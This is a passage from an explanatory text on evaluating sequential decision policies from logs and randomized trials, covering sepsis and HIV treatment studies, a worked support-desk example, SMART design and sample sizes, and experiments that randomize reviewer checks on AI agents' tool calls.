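| Score naive policies | An estimator that favors easy cases | Bias that affects only the learned policy |
| Recover the logging policy's known value | A faulty outcome model, simulator or reward calculation | Hidden confounding |
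| Change the estimator, reward and random seed | A conclusion that depends on arbitrary choices | An error common to every version |
| Use negative controls | Hidden differences between cases | Hidden differences unrelated to the control |
| Have experts review the cases with the most weight | Data errors, implausible actions and unusual matches | Hidden information that experts can't see either |
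| Try the method in a simulator | Too little data for the estimator | Ways in which reality differs from the simulator |
| Compare with a randomized result | Any bias larger than the sampling error | Bias in decisions the trial didn't randomize |

### Naive policies and the known value

Random, do-nothing and always-act policies take minutes to evaluate, and if one of them unexpectedly beats the staff, that is a reason to investigate. In the support log without the persistence column, "never escalate" after a diagnosis scores 0.84, while staff averaged 0.792. An analyst who thinks the specialists are useful should suspect this estimate, and would be right to. But a naive policy can really do better than staff, as "always escalate" does with a true value of 0.81. The analyst needs to know the work well enough to recognize when a result is surprising.

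The logging policy's value is known because the log contains its results. Gottesman and colleagues show how to calculate what an estimator should return. With mortality m, a discount factor γ per step and an average stay of T steps,

V ≈ γᵀ · 100 · (1 − 2m)

In this study, mortality (m) was 0.21, the discount factor (γ) was 0.95 and stays lasted 13 time steps (T), so the value of the clinicians' policy was about 30. The same formula gives about 50 if nobody dies. The outcome model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

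Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Komorowski and colleagues used their model to simulate 2.5 million patient courses under the clinicians' policy, and got a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the results of the clinicians' choices, but not that it predicts the results of other choices. In the support log without persistence, an outcome model recovers the staff's average of 0.792 exactly but ranks the two escalation policies in the wrong order.

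Weighting also passes the test almost automatically, since the logging policy's weights are all 1. A harder test uses two groups of staff who work differently. The analyst estimates the evening shift's value from the day shift's tickets, adjusting for any differences between the tickets the two shifts receive, and compares the estimate with the evening shift's actual average.

### Changing the arbitrary choices

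Many choices in an analysis shouldn't affect its result. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starts for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. A developer can run the same test on an agent by retraining it with several seeds and counting how often the versions choose the same action.

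When different rewards produce different rankings, the company may face a real choice between goals, which it should make before it sees the results.

### Negative controls

A *negative-control outcome* is something the action can't affect but hidden confounders can. For the support desk, it could be the customer's rating of a ticket from last month. Suppose this rating averages 0.60 for customers whose tickets staff escalated today and 0.70 for other customers with the same recorded history. Today's escalation can't have caused the gap, so staff must be escalating tickets from customers who were already less happy. If that unhappiness also lowers today's scores, the estimated effect of escalation is biased.

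The control has to share the confounders the analyst is worried about. In the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, the control was whether a death fell in an odd or even time block. Unmeasured severity of illness would raise deaths in both kinds of block, so an estimate could pass this test even with strong confounding. The test is better at catching errors in the analysis itself.

They also used a *negative-control exposure*, which is an action that should show no effect. Theirs was starting vasopressin for everyone two hours after the onset of shock. But their own rule usually recommends starting at around four hours, so early vasopressin might help, which would make a benefit from the control hard to interpret.

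### Reviewing the cases that matter most

Komorowski and colleagues objected to a hand-picked patient, and choosing cases by their influence on the estimate avoids that problem. If a ticket has a share s of the total weight and an outcome Y, removing it changes a self-normalized estimate V̂ by

s/(1 − s) · (V̂ − Y)

A ticket with 20% of the weight and a score of 0 lowers an estimate from 1.0 to 0.8. Somebody who knows the work should read that ticket. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes two related proposals from sepsis research, one to identify the decisions with high evaluation weight and one to display patient courses that may explain the policy's behavior.

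Reviewers should also look at where the new policy departs from practice. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favored an option that hardly ever appeared in the data. A doctor would notice this quickly, and may also remember relevant information missing from the log.

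### Simulators with known truth

In a simulator, the analyst can run the new policy and measure its real value. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built one for long-term care, *EpiCare* (2024), with invented diseases whose true state the doctor can't see. For each of eight diseases, they simulated a trial that randomized every treatment and generated 131,072 patient courses. They trained several policies on these data, estimated each policy's value from a second set of the same size, then measured its actual performance in the simulator. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error of these estimates for four of the policies.

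| Estimator | Behavior cloning | Implicit Q-learning | Deep Q-network | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 2.3 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Self-normalized weighting | 2.3 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Self-normalized, per decision | 6.7 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Outcome model | 12.3 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

For one disease, the three Q-learning policies had true values between 76.5 and 79.4, so even an error of 11 is far too large to rank them. The estimates were accurate only for policies that stayed close to the logging policy. The others failed even though there was no hidden confounding and there were far more patients than in a normal trial.

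In the simulator, learning also depended on the source of the log. Conservative Q-learning scored 79.4 when it learned from randomized treatment and 54.3 when it learned from simulated expert care. The deep Q-network's score fell from 77.0 to −59.6 with the same change. Behavior cloning did better with the experts' data.

Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder than their simulator, so they treat its results as an upper limit. That is plausible, though a developer should match the simulator's sequence length and number of actions to the real task. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic treatment regime for electronic health record*, also uses a simulator, DTR-Bench, which covers four clinical tasks with noise, missing data and differences in how patients respond to drugs. Common reinforcement learning algorithms performed inconsistently when these conditions changed, so one good result in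 a clean simulator is weak evidence.

### Comparing with a randomized result

Only randomization directly tests the assumption that staff had no relevant hidden information. If a trial has already compared two of the policies in a log, the analyst should try to reproduce its result from the log before estimating the value of a new policy. The analysis of the log has to follow the trial's protocol, because otherwise a difference between the results could come from the mismatch in protocol rather than from hidden information.

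It can be hard to find a randomized trial that tested the same treatment rule as the estimate, as the case of vasopressin shows. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, earlier randomized trials of the drug in sepsis did not show a significant reduction in mortality. That should lower confidence that giving it to most patients has a large benefit. But those trials don't refute the study's estimate, because they didn't test a rule that chooses when to give the drug to each patient.

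The support desk could easily test the estimate itself by randomizing the first action for 2,000 new tickets, having staff escalate only persisting problems, and checking whether diagnosing first raises satisfaction by the 0.09 estimated from the log. If scores are 0 or 1, the trial's standard error would be about 0.02. A match would support the log's estimate for the first decision, but it would provide little evidence about escalation, because by then staff may know things they didn't know when the ticket arrived.

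## Deciding when a sequential randomized trial is needed

For almost thirty years, HIV specialists disagreed about when people with the virus should start antiretroviral drugs. Most proposals were dynamic treatment regimes of the form "start when the CD4 count falls below x". Starting early might prevent lasting damage to the immune system, but the drugs had serious side effects, patients had to take them for life, and missed doses could make the virus resistant. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* (Geffen and Low, 2017) describes how the US guidelines lowered x from 500 in 1987 to 350 in 2001 and 200 in 2003, then raised it to 350 in 2007 and 500 in 2009.

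Concorde, an early trial that began in 1988, explains some of the caution. It gave people with HIV but no symptoms the drug AZT either immediately or once their health declined. In the immediate group, 176 of 877 people developed AIDS or died, compared with 171 of 872 in the deferred group. Starting early brought no benefit and made resistance more likely. From the mid-1990s, three-drug combinations made resistance much less of a problem, so Concorde couldn't show when to start them.

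### Two analyses of patient records

In April 2009, two research groups published large observational analyses. One of them, *Effect of Early versus Deferred Antiretroviral Therapy for HIV on Survival* (Kitahata, Gange and colleagues, 2009), used the records of 17,517 people in the United States and Canada who had no symptoms and had never taken antiretroviral drugs. The analysts set up the comparison like a trial. People who started treatment within six months of their first CD4 count in a given range formed the early group, and everyone else formed the deferred group. The analysts censored people in the deferred group who started later while still in that range, and reweighted the others.

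| First CD4 count | People | Started early | Relative risk of death from deferring (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 351 to 500 | 8,362 | 25% | 1.69 (1.26 to 2.26) |
| Above 500 | 9,155 | 24% | 1.94 (1.37 to 2.79) |

The other analysis pooled 18 cohort studies and found much less harm from delaying treatment. According to Geffen and Low, waiting until the CD4 count fell to 251 to 350 led to more AIDS and death combined than starting at 351 to 450, but the difference in deaths alone was not statistically significant. At higher counts, the analysts found no significant harm from waiting. They recommended 350 as the minimum threshold for starting treatment, while the North American results supported starting above 500.

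The two groups asked slightly different questions. Kitahata and colleagues followed people from their first count in the range, so they observed deaths that occurred while people waited. The pooled analysis followed treated patients only from the start of treatment and had to estimate those earlier deaths from records that predated combination therapy. It also compared neighboring ranges only 100 cells wide, which should produce smaller differences, and separately analyzed people infected through injecting drugs.

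Injecting drug use was an obvious possible confounder in the North American data. People who deferred were more likely to have a history of it, and it raised the risk of death by 64%. In the 351-to-500 group, adjusting for this history cut the relative risk from 1.69 to 1.28, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.93. But excluding everyone with such a history gave a relative risk of 1.66, so it is unclear how much of the effect was due to confounding.

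Kitahata and colleagues also calculated that a hidden factor would have to quadruple both the risk of death and the odds of deferring to bring the estimate down to about 1.30. They considered confounding that strong unlikely. But adjusting for injecting drug use, which had much weaker associations with death and deferral, had already lowered the estimate about that far, so the calculation is less reassuring than it seems.

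Another objection, which Geffen and Low write about, is that the study's novel methods introduced a bias in favor of early treatment. Kitahata and colleagues replied to critics that the data still supported early treatment after allowing for this bias. Lundgren, Babiker and colleagues, several of whom were running a trial of the question, doubted in *When to start antiretroviral therapy* (2013) that the early starters were typical patients. Those who started above 500 died at a rate of 1.3 per 100 person-years, far higher than in other studies. In the later trial, the rate with immediate treatment was 0.17.

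Better-known methods didn't bring agreement either. *When to initiate combined antiretroviral therapy to reduce mortality and AIDS-defining illness* (Cain, Logan and colleagues, 2011) reports another large analysis, by a team that included Robins and Hernán. It is one of four observational studies counted by Lundgren and colleagues. Two of the four found more deaths when people with counts between 350 and 500 waited to start treatment, and the other two, including this one, did not. For counts above 500, one study found more deaths with waiting and two didn't.

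### The START trial

The START trial randomized 4,685 adults with HIV and CD4 counts above 500, at 215 sites in 35 countries. Half were to start treatment immediately, and the others were to wait until their count fell to 350, they developed AIDS, or another condition required treatment. The main outcome was death or a serious illness, whether or not it was related to AIDS. *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy in Early Asymptomatic HIV Infection* (INSIGHT START Study Group, 2015) reports the results after an average of three years.

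| Outcome | Immediate | Deferred | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness or death | 42 | 96 | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62) |
| Serious AIDS-related event | 14 | 50 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.50) |
| Serious event unrelated to AIDS | 29 | 47 | 0.61 (0.38 to 0.97) |
| Death from any cause | 12 | 21 | 0.58 (0.28 to 1.17) |

An independent monitoring board reviewed the results in May 2015, when about 60% of the planned events had occurred, and recommended offering treatment to everyone in the deferred group. A smaller trial in Côte d'Ivoire, TEMPRANO, led to the same conclusion. The *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society adult antiretroviral therapy guidelines* changed in response to the two trials, and Geffen and Low consider the dispute settled by mid-2015.

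START settled whether people with counts above 500 should begin at once or wait until their count fell to 350. It didn't test any threshold in between, and it didn't confirm the North American estimate for deaths. Inverting its hazard ratio gives a relative risk of 1.72 from deferring, close to the 1.94 estimated from the records, but with only 33 deaths the interval runs from 0.85 to 3.57. The clear benefit of starting at once was in preventing serious illness, which the observational studies had measured poorly.

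The absolute benefit was also small, at about one event prevented for every 130 person-years. *Prioritization of antiretroviral therapy in patients with high CD4 counts* (Schechter, 2018) argues from START's subgroups that a temporary delay is safer for some people, such as those under 30 or with little virus in their blood. Researchers kept following the participants for several years after the main result. *Long Term Benefits from Early Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation in HIV Infection* (Babiker, Lundgren and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of the excess risk disappears once people who deferred treatment start it. *Early antiretroviral therapy and long-term cancer risk in HIV* covers nine years of cancer outcomes.

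### When a log is enough

START compared two complete regimes, so it randomized each person only once. A company with a log of past decisions has to determine whether it needs a trial and, if so, which decisions to randomize.

A team deciding whether to run a trial should first compare the hidden confounding it considers plausible with the amount that would make its conclusion uncertain. In the support log without the persistence column, the ranking of "always escalate" and "never escalate" became uncertain at Λ = 1.8, and staff's account of their decisions implied a Λ of about 6.5. Another analysis of the same log couldn't resolve that uncertainty, so the desk should randomize escalation. If an AI model made the decisions and the log records its full input and action probabilities, the log is already a randomized experiment for every action the model took reasonably often.

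To learn how well an untried action works, somebody has to try it. In the earlier example, where escalating after a failed diagnosis was banned, the value of a policy that escalates there could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93. Even 50 escalated tickets would narrow this range more than a million tickets collected under the ban.

Delayed effects make a log harder to trust, but an analyst can still use one that contains every sequence of actions to show that diagnosis helps specialists later. This requires assuming exchangeability at both decisions, and small biases at each decision may add up.

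The case for a trial is stronger when two policies have similar estimated values, because a larger log reduces sampling error but not bias. If information missing from the log could shift an estimate by 0.05, no number of logged tickets will reliably rank two policies that differ by 0.02. A trial could rank them, but detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tickets. If a difference of 0.02 doesn't matter to the company, it can skip the trial and choose the cheaper policy.

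The consequences of a mistake matter as well. A support desk can withdraw a bad policy within a week, but the wrong CD4 threshold could have put millions of people on lifelong drugs too soon, or left them to become seriously ill. The log may also omit the outcomes that would show harm. None of the four observational studies had data on cancer or serious organ disease, and Lundgren and colleagues point out that these drugs can damage the kidneys, bones and heart.

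The original support log is a fairly good case for relying on observational data, at least for the first decision. Staff chose between a quick fix and a diagnosis effectively at random, they tried both hundreds of times, and the estimated difference between them is 0.09. If the desk believes that description, it could start with diagnosis and run an experiment only on escalation.

### The case against randomizing

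If one option is worse, a trial assigns some people to it. In START, 54 more people in the deferred group than in the immediate group had a serious illness or died. Before the result was known, experts disagreed about whether this risk was acceptable. In 2010, some of the researchers behind the 18-cohort analysis wrote that there was no convincing evidence of net harm from deferring treatment until the CD4 count fell to 350, and urged doctors to keep enrolling patients. *When to start antiretroviral therapy: as soon as possible* (Franco and Saag, 2013) relied on laboratory and observational evidence, and warned that waiting for trial results could cause irreversible harm.

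Franco and Saag were right about the benefit. But specialists also had good reasons to expect early AZT to help, and the Concorde trial found that it didn't. Randomizing is easiest to defend when informed people disagree, as they did here, and when an independent board can stop the trial early. Patient representatives on its advisory board described START as a response to community demand for trial evidence instead of expert opinion.

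Trials are also slow. Researchers conceived START in the mid-2000s and had an answer in 2015. Doctors had to treat patients in the meantime, and the US guidelines removed the CD4 threshold in 2013. According to i-Base's account of the editorial accompanying the North American study, the data supported earlier treatment but weren't definitive proof. Using a log to make a provisional decision while a trial runs is often sensible, as long as the decision doesn't prevent the trial from finishing.

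A support desk can lose little by running such a trial. Suppose it randomized 1,150 tickets equally among the four combinations of first action and escalation for problems that persist. Average satisfaction would be about 0.70 rather than the usual 0.738, or roughly 47 fewer satisfied customers if each score is 0 or 1. If the trial led the desk to adopt a policy worth 0.81, the improvement would make up for this loss within about 650 tickets.

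Finally, people who join a trial may differ from those the policy is meant for. START's participants had a median age of 36 and were in generally good health. *A case study of SMART attributes* (Moodie, Karran and Shortreed, 2016) examined this problem in CATIE, a schizophrenia trial that randomized 1,460 people and randomized them again if they stopped their first drug. The paper compared CATIE with 48 conventional trials and found no evidence that CATIE's results would generalize better, even though its organizers excluded few people and let patients switch drugs, which should have attracted a broader group. CATIE's participants had slightly milder symptoms than those in the conventional trials.

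Half of CATIE's participants left before the planned 18 months ended. Its month-by-month retention was still better than in most of the conventional trials, whose median length was eight weeks. Dropout weakens the main advantage of a trial because who leaves is not randomized, so the analyst needs the same censoring weights and assumptions as with logged decisions.

### How a SMART works

A *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, or SMART, randomizes participants at the first decision and again at later ones. The options at a later decision can depend on earlier treatment and on how well it worked. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* (Norwood, Davidian and Laber, 2024) describes a SMART for cancer pain. It tested a full five-session version and a brief one-session version of Pain Coping Skills Training, a behavioral treatment.

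The researchers first assigned participants to the full or brief version with equal probability. They later classified anyone whose pain score had fallen by 30% as a responder. Then they randomized everyone again between two options that depended on the first treatment and the response. They wanted to find the sequence that reduced pain the most by the end of the second stage.

A regime that participants can follow from start to finish in such a trial is called an *embedded regime*. This trial has eight.

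| | First treatment | If pain falls by 30% | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Nothing further | Brief maintenance |
| 2 | Brief | Nothing further | Full training |
| 3 | Brief | Brief maintenance | Full training |
| 4 | Brief | Brief maintenance | Brief maintenance |
| 5 | Full | Nothing further | Full maintenance |
| 6 | Full | Nothing further | Enhanced training ("Plus") |
| 7 | Full | Full maintenance | Enhanced training ("Plus") |
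| 8 | Full | Full maintenance | Full maintenance |

Regimes 4 and 8 give everyone the same second treatment, so comparing them with the others shows whether adapting to the response is worthwhile. Each participant's treatment is consistent with two of the eight regimes. For example, someone who responds to brief training and receives nothing further has followed both regimes 1 and 2. The trial can therefore evaluate all eight regimes without recruiting a separate group for each.

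The number of embedded regimes depends on which participants the researchers randomize again. *A generalized logrank-type test for comparison of treatment regimes* (Tsiatis and Davidian, 2024) analyzes a leukemia trial with two options for an intermediate stage of treatment and two for maintenance, which gives four regimes. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* (Dai and Shete, 2016) describes an autism trial with three regimes, because the researchers randomized again only the children who responded slowly to one of the two first treatments.

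Researchers can also randomize the criterion for deciding that a treatment has failed. Dai and Shete mention an alcohol-dependence trial that assigned each patient either a strict or a lenient criterion for the first treatment. A support desk could learn how long staff should wait before treating a problem as persistent by randomizing the waiting time.

### Why separate trials can choose the wrong sequence

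Researchers could look for the best first action in one trial and the best second action in another, which may seem simpler than running a sequential trial. Suppose that, at a different support desk, a full diagnosis solves fewer problems immediately than a quick fix but gives specialists notes that help them later. Customers whose problem is fixed at the first step have an average satisfaction of 0.9.

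| Sequence | Problem persists | Satisfaction if it persists | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix, don't escalate | 40% | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Quick fix, escalate if it persists | 40% | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Diagnosis, don't escalate | 50% | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Diagnosis, escalate if it persists | 50% | 0.9 | 0.90 |

In the first trial, the quick fix solves 60% of problems and the other first action solves 50%, so the desk makes quick fixes standard. The second trial randomizes escalation for problems that persist after a quick fix, and escalation does better, by 0.6 to 0.3. Both results are correct, but the desk ends up with a policy worth 0.78 and never discovers the one worth 0.90.

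Measuring final satisfaction in the first trial wouldn't help if staff didn't escalate, because the quick fix would still score higher, 0.66 to 0.60. The desk would have found the better first action only if it already knew to escalate afterwards. Dai and Shete call this a delayed effect, because the benefit of the first treatment appears only when a particular second treatment follows. A SMART can detect it because it randomizes the second action after each first action.

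### Sample size for the support desk

To plan a SMART, the original support desk could use the values estimated from its log. It would randomize each ticket between a quick fix and a full diagnosis, then randomize escalation if the problem persists. Staff would leave fixed problems alone. The main comparison is between the two regimes that escalate persisting problems, worth 0.72 and 0.81. If scores are 0 or 1, the number of tickets needed for each first action is

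n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, and δ is the difference of 0.09. The σ² terms measure how much each ticket adds to the uncertainty about its regime.

In an ordinary trial with only these two regimes, every ticket follows its assigned regime, so each σ² is V(1 − V), which is 0.202 for the quick fix and 0.154 for the diagnosis. The desk needs about 345 tickets per regime, or 690 in total.

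In the SMART, only half of the persisting problems are escalated, so each of those tickets has to count twice. This gives

σ² = 2 · P(persists) · E[(Y − V)² | persists, escalated] + P(fixed) · E[(Y − V)² | fixed]

quick fix: 2 × 0.6 × 0.254 + 0.4 × 0.122 = 0.354

diagnosis: 2 × 0.3 × 0.284 + 0.7 × 0.098 = 0.239

The total rises to about 575 tickets for each first action, or 1,150 altogether. The extra 460 tickets let the desk also estimate the value of the two regimes that don't escalate.

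| Embedded regime | Tickets that follow it | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix, escalate if it persists | 403 | 0.72 | 0.025 |
| Quick fix, never escalate | 403 | 0.54 | 0.027 |
| Diagnosis, escalate if it persists | 489 | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| Diagnosis, never escalate | 489 | 0.72 | 0.024 |

The second column adds up to more than 1,150 because tickets with fixed problems count towards two regimes. Four separate groups of 345 would take 1,380 tickets.

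Using the g-formula instead of weights would reduce the total slightly, to about 1,110. Testing all six pairs of regimes while keeping the overall chance of a false positive at 5% would raise it to about 1,770, using a simple correction. If a fifth of customers don't leave a score, the desk has to randomize about 1,440 tickets to get 1,150 scores, and customers who answer may still differ from those who don't. The biggest risk is that the log-based estimate of the benefit of diagnosis is too high. If the true difference is 0.06, the desk needs around 2,600 tickets.

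### Adaptive and micro-randomized trials

Clinicians sometimes call a dynamic treatment regime an "adaptive intervention", which makes it easy to confuse a SMART with an adaptive trial. In most SMARTs, treatment adapts to the participant but the randomization probabilities stay fixed. A *response-adaptive trial* changes those probabilities as results arrive, so later participants are more likely to get the treatment that seems to be working.

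Norwood and colleagues combine the two designs using Thompson sampling. After an initial period of fixed randomization, they estimate the probability ρ that each embedded regime is the best. They then assign each regime with a probability proportional to ρᶜ, where c is between 0 and 1. Suppose the four support regimes have an 80%, 10%, 8% and 2% chance of being best. With c = 0.5, they receive about 55%, 19%, 17% and 9% of the next tickets. With c = 0, the split stays equal.

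Using earlier participants' outcomes to adjust the randomization probabilities can spare later participants some poor treatment. In simulations by Norwood and colleagues, it did so without making the final comparisons less precise. But misleading early results can steer the trial towards a worse regime, so they recommend a minimum probability for every option. Ordinary confidence intervals can also fail, because earlier outcomes influence later treatment assignments. The design helps little when outcomes take so long that most participants have enrolled before the first results are known.

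A *micro-randomized trial* suits interventions that people might receive hundreds of times. Suppose an app can suggest a short walk five times a day for six weeks. At each of these 210 moments, it randomizes whether to send the suggestion, unless the person is driving or otherwise unavailable. A trial with 40 people would include up to 8,400 randomized decisions. The outcome is usually short-term, such as the number of steps taken in the next half hour.

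The effect at a given moment is

E[Y(past actions, 1) − Y(past actions, 0)]

where 1 means sending the suggestion, 0 means not sending it, and the past actions are whatever the trial's earlier randomization produced. Researchers average this over the moments when people were available. They can also check whether the effect depends on the time of day or wears off over the six weeks. Because one person's outcomes resemble each other, the standard errors have to treat the data as 40 people and not as 8,400 independent cases.

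A SMART compares a few complete regimes by their final outcome, while a micro-randomized trial mainly estimates when a single small action helps in the short term. A micro-randomized trial can't directly compare whole policies, since 210 yes-or-no decisions allow 2²¹⁰ sequences and almost nobody's sequence will match any particular policy throughout. Short-term effects can also be misleading, because each suggestion might lead to a few more steps that afternoon and still make people more likely to delete the app by the end of the month. To find that out, researchers would have to randomize people to different overall rates of suggestions and compare how many still use the app.

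## Randomizing decisions inside AI agent runs

Doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so START needed thousands of people to compare two regimes. But a developer can run an AI agent on the same task as often as the budget allows, set the exact probability of each action, and log everything the agent saw. If the task is a simulation, a bad assignment harms nobody. The developer can therefore practically randomize many decisions within a single run, much as a micro-randomized trial randomizes many decisions for one person.

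Sawarni and colleagues used this approach to find out which of an agent's tool calls are worth reviewing. Reviews take time and money, and can do harm if the reviewer overrules a correct call. Estimates from an ordinary log would be poor, because people tend to review the calls that already look suspicious.

### Reviewing tool calls by coin toss

The main experiment used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles account and order requests from customers played by another language model. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, the software froze the proposal and then, with 50% probability each, either executed it directly or sent it to a reviewer, the model GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer saw the store's policy and the conversation but couldn't query the database. It could approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer. The outcome was whether the run completed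 the task.

Sawarni and colleagues tested two agents, one using GPT-5 nano and the other Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent ran 114 benchmark tasks and 114 variants ten times each, for 2,280 runs per agent. The coin flips that randomized decisions did not depend on anything about the run, so there was no hidden confounding, even from the agent's internal state.

### Three effects of a review

The value of reviewing one tool call depends on what happens to the others. Suppose a support agent always makes two calls, first looking up an order and then issuing a refund.

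| Calls reviewed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| Lookup only | 70% |
| Refund only | 75% |
| Both | 77% |

Here the two reviews partly catch the same mistakes. If a coin flip still decides whether the refund is reviewed, reviewing the lookup raises the success rate from 67.5% to 73.5%, or 6 points. If the refund is never reviewed, reviewing the lookup raises the success rate by 10 points. Reviewing both calls raises it by 17 points compared with reviewing neither.

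Statisticians call the effect of one action at one point in a sequence a *blip*. For a call with history h, it is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1, then π) − Y(0, then π) | h]

where 1 means reviewing the call, 0 means executing it directly, and π is the policy for later calls. Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities, averaging the first two over all calls of a given type in the randomized runs.

| Quantity | Policy for other calls | Extra modeling assumptions |
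|---|---|---|
| Effect of one review, later reviews random | Coin toss | None |
| Effect of one review, none later | Direct execution after this call | A correct model of the blips |
| Gain from a whole review policy | The policy itself, compared with never reviewing | A correct model of the blips |

When later reviews stay random, the doubly robust estimator is enough, because every propensity is known to be exactly 1/2.

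For the other two quantities, randomization still rules out confounding, but there are too few matching runs. If every run had ten tool calls, only about two of the 2,280 runs would go without any review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use g-estimation, the method behind A-learning, to fit a model of the blips. In the retail experiment, the blip depends on features such as the proposed tool, earlier errors and whether the customer has confirmed a change, with separate coefficients for four stages of the run. The value of a policy is then

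V(π) = E[Y + Σ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) · b(Hₜ; π)]

where Aₜ is 1 if the coin chose a review and π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy would have. The formula starts from each run's actual result. It adds a blip wherever the policy would have reviewed and the coin didn't, and subtracts one in the opposite case.

In the two-call example, 70.5% of the randomized runs succeed. To evaluate "review both", the analyst adds 2 points to the half of runs without a lookup review, because a lookup review adds that much when a refund review follows. The analyst also adds points to runs without a refund review, 15 if the lookup was not reviewed and 7 if it was. These corrections average 6.5 points across all runs and raise the estimate to the correct 77%. Every run contributes to the estimate, including those that departed from the policy at both calls.

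The calculation gives the wrong answer if the blip model is too simple, even when the randomization is perfect. For example, if the analyst assumes that reviewing the refund always helps by the same amount, and so uses the average of 11 points, the estimated gain from reviewing only the lookup would be 6 points instead of 10.

### Nine review policies

When later reviews were randomized, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls helped on average, both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. For individual tools, the intervals for the effect of review were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items but included zero for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect overall, though reviewing requests for account details helped.

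Sawarni and colleagues then estimated the gains of nine policies for GPT-5 nano from the same 2,280 runs. Each policy reviews every call of one type, such as requests for order details, and no others. To check the estimates, they ran each policy 456 times. Both methods produced positive estimates for all nine policies, and eight of the nine direct estimates fell inside the intervals from the randomized runs.

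This is better validation than most off-policy estimates get, but it is still fairly coarse. With 456 runs for each policy and for never reviewing, and success rates near one half, a direct estimate of a gain has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points. The nine comparisons also share one estimate of the value of never reviewing, so an error in that estimate would shift all of them together. Each policy reviews only one type of call, so policies that combine several types remain unchecked.

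Randomizing still saves many runs. The direct checks took 4,104 runs, and checking a tenth policy this way would take 456 more. The randomized runs can provide an estimate for a tenth policy with almost no extra work, provided the blip model suits that policy.

### The phone assistant

A second experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone on which an agent manages settings, contacts, messages and reminders. The agent can earn partial credit. Sawarni and colleagues collected 3,096 runs per agent and estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls.

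For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call in the broad group "time and calculations" raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls that convert a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A developer who looked only at the broad group could miss a useful place for a review.

The timestamp result could also be luck. If reviews had no effect anywhere, two or three of 49 such intervals would exclude zero on average. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.02, while a simple correction for 49 comparisons would require about 0.001. Sawarni and colleagues note that their intervals ignore multiple comparisons and recommend testing promising reviews in a new trial planned in advance. They also chose the structure of the ToolSandbox blip model after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals don't account for that choice.

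They used the same design to study when misleading feedback is most likely to make a coding agent break its rules.

### What limits these results

Both review experiments used fairly small models on benchmarks that frontier models may already have mastered. Reviews might help a stronger agent less, or help it in different places. The estimates are also specific to one reviewer, so they wouldn't apply to a hurried employee who approves everything.

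Sawarni and colleagues chose the features in the blip model by hand. They suggest choosing them by how well the model predicts the effect of a review when later reviews are randomized, which can be checked against the data without a blip model. But a model could pass that test and still be wrong about a policy with no later reviews.

The confidence intervals treat all runs as independent, although each retail task appears ten times. Ten runs of one task provide less information about new tasks than one run each of ten different tasks, so the intervals may be too narrow for predicting how well reviews would work on new tasks.

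The decision points were also easy to define. A company might instead prefer to step in when an agent contradicts itself or sounds more certain than it should. Another model would have to detect those moments before the coin toss, because otherwise the review could influence which moments enter the analysis.

### Randomizing the model once per session

Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026, randomly assigns a model at the start of each session, and that model normally runs the agent until the end. Users bring real work such as coding and research. In one week, Arena recorded 128,244 sessions containing 160,480 tasks. A model's score is its average outcome minus that of an average model, so adding a strong new model lowers the other models' scores.

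Random assignment is a good way to compare models, because users can't send the hard jobs to a favorite model. It can't show whether switching to a stronger model after the third failed command would help, because nothing was randomized at that point. Arena could compare complete switching rules by assigning one to each session, as Sawarni and colleagues did to check their nine policies, but each new rule would need its own sessions.

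Since November, the index has averaged four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability, and reliability with command-line tools. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the steerability score originally counted only how well a model responded after a user corrected it, so a model got no credit for needing few corrections. Similarly, the command-line score gave no credit for avoiding errors because it covered only sessions that had them. Random assignment doesn't prevent bias if the comparison then selects sessions by something the model influenced. In September and October, Arena changed the scores to include turns without corrections and sessions without errors.

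Arena also switches models automatically when a response is likely to fail and break the session. An analyst should count such a session under the model first drawn, because dropping it or crediting it to the replacement would hide the original model's failures.

### When people learn from earlier exposure

An agent can start every run with no memory of the last one, but people remember earlier runs, which complicates trials of AI advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use.

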